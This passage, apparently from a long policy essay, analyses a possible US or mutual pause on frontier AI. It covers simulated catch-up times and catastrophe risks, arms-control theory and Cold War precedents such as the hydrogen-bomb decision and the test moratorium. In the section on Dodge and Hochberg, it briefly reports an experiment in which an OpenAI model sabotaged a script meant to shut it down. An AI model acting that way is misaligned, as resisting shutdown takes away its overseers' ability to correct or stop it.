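That last expression equals 1 when there is no diffusion and rises as diffusion becomes more important. It reaches 2 when *u* is about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress. A six-month raw lead then gives a catch-up time of 12 months, with δ at about 0.133. If the gap is 100 units at the start, it closes like this:

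| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 59 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 31 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 12 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In Gan's full simulation, computing power keeps growing and better models speed up research. For the follower to still catch up in 12 months, diffusion has to supply 81 percent of its initial progress. At that level, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month.

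Gan calculated the 81 percent from the 12-month figure, which is the AI Futures Project's judgment. Under the simple formula, diffusion would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress to give the same 12 months if the raw lead were four months, and 58 percent if it were eight.

The leader can pause for less time if the follower does more of its own research and relies less on diffusion. Keeping the six-month lead and the follower's initial speed the same, Gan finds that the follower catches up in 9.1 months if diffusion supplies 61 percent of its progress, 7.6 months at 41 percent and 6.0 months with none. The estimate in the *International Agreement* therefore matches the case with no diffusion, in which an American pause does not slow Chinese labs.

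The measured gap in computing power suggests that 12 months is too long. Gan's central case implies that the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace, about what it could achieve with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. China has 11 to 14 percent of the leader's computing power, by Wang's and Parrack's estimates. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so China could work at 33 to 38 percent of the leader's pace and would catch up in 7.6 to 9.1 months. The comparison is rough because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses, but it gives some reason to plan for eight or nine months instead of a full year.

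### What a twelve-month pause does to the danger

Gan also uses a simulation to estimate the probability that either country's programme causes a catastrophe. The simulation starts when the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If both countries race from there, the probability is 80 percent. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months.

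The mutual pause does only slightly better because a follower that keeps racing spends the first year just reaching the level at which the leader stopped, where the danger is still fairly low. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can continue beyond the first year, whereas a leader pausing alone has used up its whole lead after 12 months. That leader still finishes first in the simulation, because its computing power has quadrupled during the pause and its research is much faster than the follower's. If the pace of China's own research is actually closer to a third of the American pace, restarting with no lead would be much riskier.

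All of these figures depend on an assumption about the end of the race. Gan assumes that once either country has AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, the danger from both programmes ends, perhaps because the winner intervenes to protect everyone. To do that, the winner would have to make its rival's programme safe or shut it down, and a nuclear-armed rival might treat either as an attack. Without this assumption, the follower carries on until it builds equally capable AI, and most of the benefit disappears:

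| Policy | Probability of catastrophe if the first arrival ends both dangers | If both programmes run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses 12 months, with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Leader pauses 12 months, all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Both pause 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Leader keeps to 5% capability research and 25% safety research | 41% | 86% |
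| Leader delays using new models in research | 87% | 97% |
| Leader keeps to a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Much of the risk in the right-hand column comes from the follower's slower safety research. If the follower learned as fast as the leader does at full speed, the risk from a unilateral pause would fall from 94 to 62 percent. If it kept its slower programme but also adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk would fall to 47 percent.

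In the two versions of the unilateral pause, the outcome depends heavily on what labs do with the time. In the version with safety research, they move all the computing power they had spent on capabilities into safety, which raises safety's share of the total from 5 to 55 percent. In the other, they stop both capabilities and safety research and use all their computing power to serve customers.

That second version is close to the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project proposes, in which the government makes companies spend all their computing power on outside customers. Auditors could enforce this rule without deciding which research counts as safety. The Project would prefer to allow safety research as well if regulators could separate it from capability work. In Gan's simulation, allowing it reduces the risk from 71 to 29 percent.

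### Why some safety rules backfire

The AI Futures Project has proposed both of the rules that do worse than racing in Gan's simulation. Outside assessors would estimate the risk for its monthly risk ceiling, and its delay on using new models in research might last nine months.

If the leader had no rival, the delay would cut its risk of catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent, and the ceiling to 65 percent. With a rival close behind, slowing down late means that two very dangerous programmes run at once, one of them with less safety research. The chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 percent in the race to 36 percent under the delay and 47 percent under the ceiling.

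A fixed limit on research spreads the delay more evenly. If the leader spends 5 percent of its computing power on capability research and 25 percent on safety, it stays ahead and the global risk is 41 percent.

The AI Futures Project reasonably wants to slow down late because more capable AI could help with safety research. But it accepts that more time at lower capability may be better if companies cannot stop rivals from stealing or distilling their models. It would also have the United States speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, whereas the rules in the simulation are fixed. The 97 percent figure is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed ceiling that doesn't adjust to the rival's progress than against limiting risk in general.

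Slowing down may not make the world much safer, even if the leader stays ahead. In Gan's model, the leader can keep its lead until it finishes by spending as little as 0.85 percent of its computing power on capability research, instead of the usual 50 percent. But it then takes 47 months to finish, while the follower races just behind, and the global risk is 72 percent with ordinary safety spending. If the leader instead spends 2.5 percent on capability research, the risk is 57 percent, the lowest for any constant share at that level of safety spending.

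### Better security and fewer chips

A country can lengthen its possible pause by making its models harder to copy or by slowing its rival's research. Gan estimates the effects:

| Change | Catch-up time | Risk after the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Growth of the follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Follower's own research slowed by 25% | 13.5 months | 24% |
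| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 18% |

Halving diffusion adds the most time, but it is a much larger cut than slowing research by a quarter. Small cuts in diffusion or research speed are about equally effective, with a 10 percent cut in either adding roughly 0.6 months. The better policy is therefore whichever can achieve the larger cut with acceptable drawbacks, but Gan does not estimate the drawbacks of either.

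The table understates the case for better security. In the model, diffusion closes the gap gradually, but a spy who stole a finished AI system could close it at once. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might have it soon afterwards. The group suggests that the United States could end up with a larger lead by slowing down and using the time to improve security. On that view, a leader whose secrets are easy to steal loses less by pausing than the size of its lead implies.

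Chip controls work more slowly, but they limit how much research a rival can do by itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's products to improve substantially by 2030 but think export controls will probably keep it from catching up with Nvidia. One bottleneck is the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

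Buying finished chips would help China much more. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported from the United States in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, even without copying anything.

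Parrack argues that computing power is a more important American advantage than a research lead of a few months. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so it could recover quickly from a slowdown. But this advantage could shrink if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed.

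### Which numbers are measured

The raw lead is the best-measured number in Gan's calculation, although different tests give results several months apart. The assumption that computing power doubles every six months is close to Emberson's worldwide figure of seven months, but China's rate matters most and may differ.

Nobody can observe catch-up time directly until a leader pauses. Researchers could still estimate diffusion by watching whether Chinese progress slows when American companies restrict access to a model or delay its release. They could also measure how much computing power Chinese labs devote to their own frontier research, which would show whether 13 percent or a third of the American pace is more realistic.

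The danger figures are much less well supported. The AI Futures Project offered both the 75 percent risk for the leader's programme and the 18-month length of a race as examples for a policy proposal. When Gan doubles the race to 36 months and keeps the 75 percent risk, the leader does best to wait nearly 15 months and then pause for about 12, instead of pausing at the start. Even with that pause, the global risk is 49 percent instead of 29 percent.

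## What does arms-control theory require of a mutual pause?

The United States could pause alone for perhaps eight to twelve months before China caught up, so a longer pause would probably need China's cooperation. Cold War strategists faced a similar problem, because the United States and the Soviet Union each expected the worst of the other but both feared nuclear war. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, set out the classic answer in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). The political scientist Robert Jervis quotes their definition in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. It says that arms control rests on recognizing that even potential enemies have a common interest in military matters and can cooperate on them. Arms control aims to make war less likely, less destructive if it happens, and cheaper to prepare for.

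An AI pause could serve all three aims. Neither country would have to fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, both would have fewer dangerous capabilities to use in a war, and both could spend less on outpacing each other. Many who support a pause worry mainly that developers will lose control of their own systems, which none of the three aims covers. The closest Cold War equivalent to this loss of control is accidental war, which neither side wants and neither can fully prevent alone.

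In 1961 Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, also distinguished disarmament, which means reducing or abolishing weapons, from arms control, which means restraint in the number of weapons states hold, the kinds they build, or where and how they use them. A pause is arms control in this sense, since nobody has to delete an existing model. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article published the same year, Schelling warns that arms control may not reduce the level of armament. For example, if both sides replaced vulnerable missiles with ones that could survive a surprise attack, they might spend more but have less reason to strike first.

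A limit on weapons can make things worse. Schelling thought that cheating would bring a larger advantage when both sides had few weapons, so an arms race that began from a low level might be more violent. An AI pause carries a similar risk if both countries keep adding chips, because the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance by breaking it.

Rivals can practice arms control without a treaty. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960 and reprinted in 2005, Schelling pointed out that the superpowers did not jam each other's military communications, and that their bombers seemed to keep to patrol lines nobody had negotiated. He also counted the informal halt in nuclear testing at the time as arms control, because each side would probably have resumed testing if the other had. A country that stops while its rival carries on has only made an offer,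 which becomes arms control when the rival restrains itself too.

Informal limits have to be simple. Schelling thought two enemies were far more likely to agree tacitly on using no nuclear weapons than on using only small ones. By the same reasoning, "no new frontier training" is a better informal limit than "slower training", because each side would measure a slower pace differently.

### How self-defense can look like a threat

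In a security dilemma, a country that arms to protect itself can make its rival less secure. The rival arms in response, and both may end up in more danger than before. Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage and whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

The security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones. A peaceful country then has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor, and may have to use them first. If the two kinds look different, a peaceful country can show its intentions by not buying offensive weapons. If defenders have the advantage, countries may still alarm each other, but each can make itself fairly safe without matching everything the other builds.

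AI rates poorly on the second variable. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help a country repair its own systems or break into another's, and civilian customers can use the same model to write ordinary code. Even the developer may not know before training what the model will be able to do.

The first variable is harder to judge. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, but whoever has the best model first can repair its own flaws before anyone else finds them. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that artificial general intelligence would let a country safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. He points out that the defender could use decoys and other ways of delivering its weapons, and the attacker could never test its plan in the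 real world. In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right.

Wars can start from ambition as well as fear, so reassurance helps with a frightened rival but can encourage an ambitious one. Jervis contrasts 1914, which many people blame on threats that frightened the other side, with the Second World War, which followed Britain's attempts to conciliate an aggressor. Americans disagree about a pause partly because they disagree about which kind of rival China is. Even bitter enemies share some interests, and Jervis notes that both sides in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas. But the more ambitious China's aims are, the fewer limits the United States and China would both accept.

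### Small steps that invite a response

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, proposed a way to begin without trust or a treaty in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. It works roughly like this:

1. A government announces a series of small steps to reduce tension and gives the date of each.
2. It invites its rival to respond with steps of its own, but does not make the first step depend on a response.
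3. It carries out each step on time and in a way the rival can check.
4. It keeps enough weapons to deter an attack, and answers any attempt to exploit its restraint with a limited response.
5. If the rival reciprocates, it takes larger steps.

The United States might, for example, announce a two-month delay in American labs' largest training runs and let Chinese observers confirm it. China could then choose a comparable step. If it did, the next delay might last four months and cover more of the labs' research.

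This is much less risky than a full unilateral pause, because the United States would keep most of its lead if China did nothing, and it is faster than waiting for a treaty. Under a reciprocal condition, a country does nothing until the other side acts. Schelling's version of informal restraint lies in between, since a country acts first but continues only while its rival does something comparable.

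A step that is safe to take may also be too small to matter. Lifland estimates that delaying one training run gains only a few days, so China could reasonably dismiss such an offer. Early steps could instead give China something it values, such as a look inside a data center.

*Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, compares unilateral action, informal bargaining and negotiation. It considers four problems: a government may misrepresent its actions, its rival may lack good intelligence or misinterpret what it sees, and leaders may not fully control the people who carry out policy. All four apply to AI. Private companies do most AI development, so a government could promise restraint in good faith without knowing that a lab in its country was still training models.

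### When inspectors can see too much

Countries rarely agree to avoid arms races, even though arms races are expensive. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the risk that inspectors will learn how to attack the country they inspect. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a country can dispel this fear by allowing inspections.

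In their model, one country agrees not to arm and the other monitors it. A secret arms project costs *k* and has probability λ of succeeding in each period. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Success soon becomes obvious, so a cheat can lose the rewards of the deal either way. Let S be the most that the monitoring country can offer as a reward, and G the value of having the weapon instead of being caught without it. If we ignore the discount for later payoffs, a deal can prevent cheating when

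[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − *k*.

Suppose S = 10, G = 40 and *k* = 1. If a project has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, the monitor needs at least a 22 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to 63 percent. An AI pause could face the same problem, because AI that speeds up research would also speed up secret research.

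Besides this transparency requirement, a deal must meet a security requirement: inspections must not reveal so much that the monitoring country would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitor would discover cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both countries can arm.

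Their historical cases fit this account. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his security service's offices. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspections could have revealed how to do it. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had. Battleships were an exception, because they took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction.

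The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles became possible after both governments found a less revealing form of inspection. The United States had first demanded "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but concluded that it could not accept them itself. The final arrangement included a sensor at a missile factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing details of other missiles.

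Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so they show that the trade-off occurs in very different settings, but not how often it prevents a deal. Good monitoring also does not guarantee that an agreement will last. Germany and Japan abandoned the naval treaties after political changes at home, even though the treaties remained easy to monitor.

For AI, the trade-off between verification and secrecy looks severe. The data centers that train models may also serve military customers, and they hold companies' most valuable secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look almost the same and appear throughout the economy. Inspectors would have to examine a great deal to verify compliance, and would learn economic and military secrets in the process. Vaynman and Volpe propose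 that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would require military AI to carry watermarks or run on distinct hardware. That might help with limits on weapons, but a pause would have to cover civilian models as well.

A neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether the United States and China were each complying. Both countries would have to believe that the inspector was impartial and that the other had not infiltrated it. The United States reportedly did this to the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. The burden of inspection would also be unequal, because China can already learn a lot from American newspapers, company announcements and court cases, while the United States would need inspections to learn as much about China.

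### Equal limits and balanced obligations

Two countries can accept different limits and still have a balanced agreement. Schelling imagined a case in which each side feels safe as long as its rival has less than twice as many missiles. Any ratio between one-half and two would then be stable, provided both sides knew the numbers.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits on battleships and other capital ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Japan accepted three fifths of the American total partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications across much of the western Pacific. The American fleet also had two oceans to defend.

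The superpowers did something similar in SALT I, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Their five-year agreement of 1972 froze the United States at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missile launchers and the Soviet Union at about 1,600. It also allowed the Soviet Union more missiles on submarines. The United States had more bombers and led in putting several warheads on one missile, and the agreement limited neither.

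In both cases, the side that accepted a lower limit had other advantages to compensate, but people at home resented the lower number. Many Japanese naval officers considered the ratio humiliating, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. After SALT I, Congress asked that any future treaty not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. War on the Rocks, a defense publication, suggests rethinking the assumption that arms control must preserve parity and symmetry. That may be good strategy, but politicians will still find equal limits easier to defend.

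An AI agreement would have to balance the interests of a leader and a follower. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to hold back China's AI development to obtain a mutual deal. If China expects to fall further behind without an agreement, it has more reason to sign one, unless it doubts that the United States would stop holding it back if it signed. Thorbecke, by contrast, wants to keep safety talks separate from the economic contest because she thinks existential risks should not become bargaining chips.

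If Goldstein and Salib are right, a permanent freeze at current levels is not a realistic offer. The alternatives have different drawbacks:

| Terms | Why China might accept | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Both freeze now, for a fixed term | Second place is temporary. | Little at first, but China could race once the term ended. |
| Both stop at the current American level | China can draw level before it has to stop. | Its lead in models, though not in computing power. |
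| Both freeze now, and China gets more chips | It gains economically and its industry grows. | Safety from a breakout, because China could advance faster if it cheated. |
| Both freeze now, and China can use American models | It gets many of the benefits without building the models. | Some economic advantage, and some secrets if China copies the models. |

Stopping at the American level comes closest to SALT I. China's models would equal America's, while the United States would keep perhaps seven to nine times as much computing power as China. Americans could see that advantage as insurance against Chinese cheating, but China would see that it lets the United States break out of the pause faster. China might therefore ask for limits on computing power too.

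Each addition makes the agreement more complicated, and informal agreements last best when they are simple. But Schelling thought larger packages were easier to balance, because a measure that favored one side could offset one that favored the other. The United States and China could begin a short halt informally, but would probably have to negotiate a long pause that satisfied both.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, had earlier proposed that both governments back a single leading lab. Neither country would then be behind the other, but the lab would keep developing AI, so this would not be a pause.

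### Six tests for a mutual pause

These arguments suggest six tests for any proposed pause. A country acting alone can fully meet only two.

| Test | What it requires | Can one country meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| A defined object | Everyone can tell which work must stop. | Yes. It can define its own limit. |
| The necessary parties | Every country that could exploit the pause takes part. | Only if no rival could catch up while it lasts. |
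| Balanced obligations | Each party prefers the terms to continuing the race. | No. The rival has no obligations. |
| Verification | Each side can detect important violations without learning too many other secrets. | Half of it. It can open its own labs but not its rival's. |
| A usable response to cheating | A victim can respond in time, and would be willing to. | Partly. It can resume work, but the rival has broken no promise. |
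| A term with an exit | The parties know when the pause ends and how to leave early. | Yes. It can set its own end date. |

A unilateral pause that fails some of these tests can still be justified, for example because a country's own next model is too dangerous to build. It would then be a safety measure and not arms control. GRIT is a way of moving from a safety measure to arms control, since each response from the rival makes the obligations less one-sided.

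A response to a violation is usable only if a government is prepared to carry it out. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to preserve the agreement, and continues to comply long after its opponents have stopped. A government in that position might detect a secret training run and then spend months debating whether the evidence was strong enough to act on. An agreement could reduce this risk by specifying in advance how much evidence would allow the complying side to resume development, and how much work it could restart.

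An agreement's term matters because the reasons for a limit can change. Schelling cautioned that a satellite that warned both sides of an attack might, a year later, help one of them choose targets. AI changes faster than missiles did, and progress in safety research could make the pause unnecessary.

### Is AI too general for arms control?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that applying arms control to AI is a category error, because arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, while AI is a general capability. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, or help design a protein, and an inspector would see no change in it. Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. They want the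 United States to advance as fast as it can and deny its rivals chips, chipmaking equipment and expertise.

The point about general use is a better argument against banning only military AI than against a pause, which stops the development of stronger models whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman similarly observe that governments between the world wars could not easily verify a ban on military vehicles, because civilian factories could switch to making them. A ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to verify, but far too expensive for the civilian economy. A pause is less drastic because people can keep using existing models, though they would lose the benefits of better ones.

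Dodge and Hochberg's policy also depends on controlling physical inputs. If chips and chipmaking equipment are scarce enough to deny to China, they should be scarce enough to count, at least roughly. They could reply that export controls do not require Chinese cooperation. But the leaks they describe, such as Chinese organizations using restricted chips through cloud services, would be a problem for both export controls and a mutual pause.

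Their prediction that China would cheat does not by itself rule out an agreement, since a pact like Wagman's does not depend on trust. Schelling even thought enemies might understand each other more easily if they openly acknowledged their distrust. But if China expected to cheat undetected, it would have reason to sign and keep building. The prediction is therefore a much stronger argument against a pause nobody can verify than against one with good monitoring and a credible response to cheating.

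Dodge and Hochberg's alternative does not address the danger from American systems. They describe an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, and they consider controlling the spread of such technology extremely important. Keeping chips from China would not make that model safer, and advancing as fast as possible could leave OpenAI less time to correct it.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) reports that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. The agreement shows that the United States and China can find a common interest in restricting AI. It is poor evidence that they could sustain a pause, because they gave up little by making the promise and neither can easily check whether the other keeps it.

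Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, accept much of the technical objection. Nuclear inspectors could measure physical signals such as the neutrons a warhead emits, but nobody has an equally reliable way to tell what harm an AI system might do. AI also changes so quickly that an agreement could be obsolete before diplomats finish negotiating it. They think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, but suggest that governments begin by sharing information about their research. This would not pause development, but either government could start without a treaty.

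## What happened when states stopped first?

Governments have several times given up a weapon, or considered doing so, before a rival agreed to do the same. Most of the well-known cases come from the Cold War. The case that most resembles a pause in frontier AI is the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, which both the United States and the Soviet Union went on to develop.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–52

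The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". Such a bomb would use an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and might be up to a thousand times as powerful as existing bombs, but nobody yet knew how to build one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort.

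The General Advisory Committee (1949), under J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought an effort to build a hydrogen bomb had a better than even chance of success within five years, but all eight members present opposed it. They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six wanted it to renounce the weapon whatever the Soviet Union did. These six argued that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a hydrogen bomb of its own.

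The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the president to condemn the weapon and invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. The plan needed no inspectors. The committee believed that nobody could be confident of a design without exploding it, and Fermi and Rabi thought the United States would very probably detect another country's test. If another country did cheat, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi were less clear about what should happen if Moscow refused the pledge. According to the committee's summary, some members wanted a promise that depended on the Soviet reply, but Fermi and Rabi also called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light".

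President Truman ordered the hydrogen bomb programme to go ahead on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described the final meeting in The New York Review of Books in 1982. It lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers nodded, and he concluded that the United States had no choice. According to Bundy, neither government ever raised an alternative to the bomb with the other, and nobody put the Fermi-Rabi idea to Truman.

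Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear policy, points out that Truman had good reason to doubt that Stalin would hold back. The chemist Harold Urey disliked the hydrogen bomb, but he thought Americans would lose their liberties if they deliberately lost the arms race.

A second chance came in 1952, when American scientists had found a promising design for a hydrogen bomb and planned to test it on 1 November. In May, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the Second World War, suggested that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union made the same promise. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record his argument that the United States would learn whether the Soviets kept their word without inspecting their territory. One official objected that this would undercut the American position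 that disarmament had to begin with disclosure and inspection. Everyone at the meeting agreed that stopping alone was the last thing the United States wanted.

The panel, which Oppenheimer also chaired, later urged the government to postpone the test. It warned that a successful explosion would prove to Soviet scientists that the weapon was possible and push them to work harder. Paul Nitze of the State Department replied that Moscow would use a ban to catch up and then break it. Senior officials dismissed the idea in October, and the test took place on schedule.

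### Could the United States have waited?

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that following the committee's advice would have been safe even if the Soviet Union had ignored it. He started from what each side really tested:

| Date | Country | Device | Explosive power, in megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 |
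| November 1952 | United States | "King", a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion | A few tenths |
| March 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a design that engineers could easily adapt for aircraft | 15 |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb | A few |

In York's worst plausible case, the United States begins a crash programme only after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953, and Soviet scientists still succeed in November 1955. If the American programme then takes as long as it did after Truman's decision, the first American test comes in April 1956, five months after the Soviet success. York thought better computers and continued research on smaller fusion reactions could have brought the American test forward to as early as September 1955, two months ahead of the Soviet Union.

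A few months would not have mattered much, because turning a prototype into a large stock of weapons usually takes several years. The United States had more production capacity, and in the meantime it would have had its atomic bombs, including the half-megaton "King". York believed that the Soviet Union would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958, because no American test would have shown its scientists that a better design existed. He thought there was a much less than even chance that American restraint would have prevented the weapon from ever being built, but he considered the benefit large enough to justify a small risk.

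Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically. A president who stayed out would have suffered heavy political damage at home if the Soviet Union had then seemed to break through. Bundy therefore thought Truman was right to race rather than stop alone, the only two options he was given. He objected that nobody had offered Truman a mutual ban on testing.

York's more hopeful case also faces technical objections. It assumes that the American test of 1952 helped Soviet scientists, but later historical work suggests that they reached their design independently and probably lacked the equipment to learn much from the fallout. If so, his worst case is the better guide.

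York's case also benefits from hindsight, because he knew that the Soviet Union would need until November 1955 and that a workable American design existed. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised that design in 1951 while working on the programme York would have postponed, and nobody can be sure that a later team would have found it as quickly. The United States also needed a warning, and in York's account the Soviet test of August 1953 gives it 27 months' notice. A rival that skipped the intermediate design used in that test would have given none.

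Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have carried on either way. This is strong evidence that an American example would not have stopped the Soviet programme. It weakens York's argument less, because York already assumed that the programme would continue.

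### The nuclear-test moratorium of 1958–61

Nuclear tests were easier to give up than a new weapon because both sides could stop testing and later resume. In August 1957 the United States offered to suspend testing for up to two years, but only as part of a wider disarmament agreement (Eisenhower, 1957, *Statement by the President After Authorizing Inclusion of Nuclear Test Suspension*).

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests so far, the Soviet Union became the first nuclear power to announce that it would stop testing, and it appealed to the others to do the same. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), President Eisenhower complained that Moscow had announced its halt "in bold headlines" but had added "in small type" that it might resume if the United States carried out its own planned tests. The United States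 carried them out, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn.

Meanwhile, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that an international system could detect violations of a test ban. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). The suspension could continue year by year if inspections were working and wider arms control was progressing.

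The talks opened on 31 October 1958, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union tested again in the first days of November. Eisenhower's offer allowed him to resume testing in response, which would have ended the moratorium in its first week. Instead, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), he announced that the United States was free of its obligation but would continue the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too.

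The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted almost three years without a treaty, but its terms grew weaker. The two sides could not agree on how well instruments could detect underground explosions. The American commitment expired at the end of 1959. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) promised only to give notice before resuming tests, and said that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. Los Alamos carried out experiments with a tiny nuclear yield, which American officials did not count as tests. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

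On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It tested a bomb two days later and exploded more than 50 that autumn, including the largest in history, at about 50 megatons. It must have been preparing for some time. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

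The Soviet Union gained several months of atmospheric testing by preparing first, though this did not overturn the nuclear balance. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations from outside the others' territory. The treaty did not ban underground tests, which they had argued about the longest.

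### A renunciation that the Soviet Union betrayed

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without setting any conditions. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense, such as vaccines. His advisers considered the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It also had an interest in discouraging cheap weapons that poorer countries could use against it.

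The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 made a treaty easier to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly under the cover of Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people.

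Laboratories and fermenters that make vaccines can also make weapons, so satellite photographs revealed little. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned much more from a scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992. Some of the people who worked on it had believed that the United States was also violating the ban on such weapons.

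Even with this knowledge, Nixon's decision is defensible. American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, and Nixon gave up weapons that his military advisers did not much want. The mistake was to treat the Soviet signature as evidence that the Soviet Union had stopped. The same mistake would be dangerous for a country whose safety depended on its rival stopping too.

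### The Soviet test halt of 1985–87

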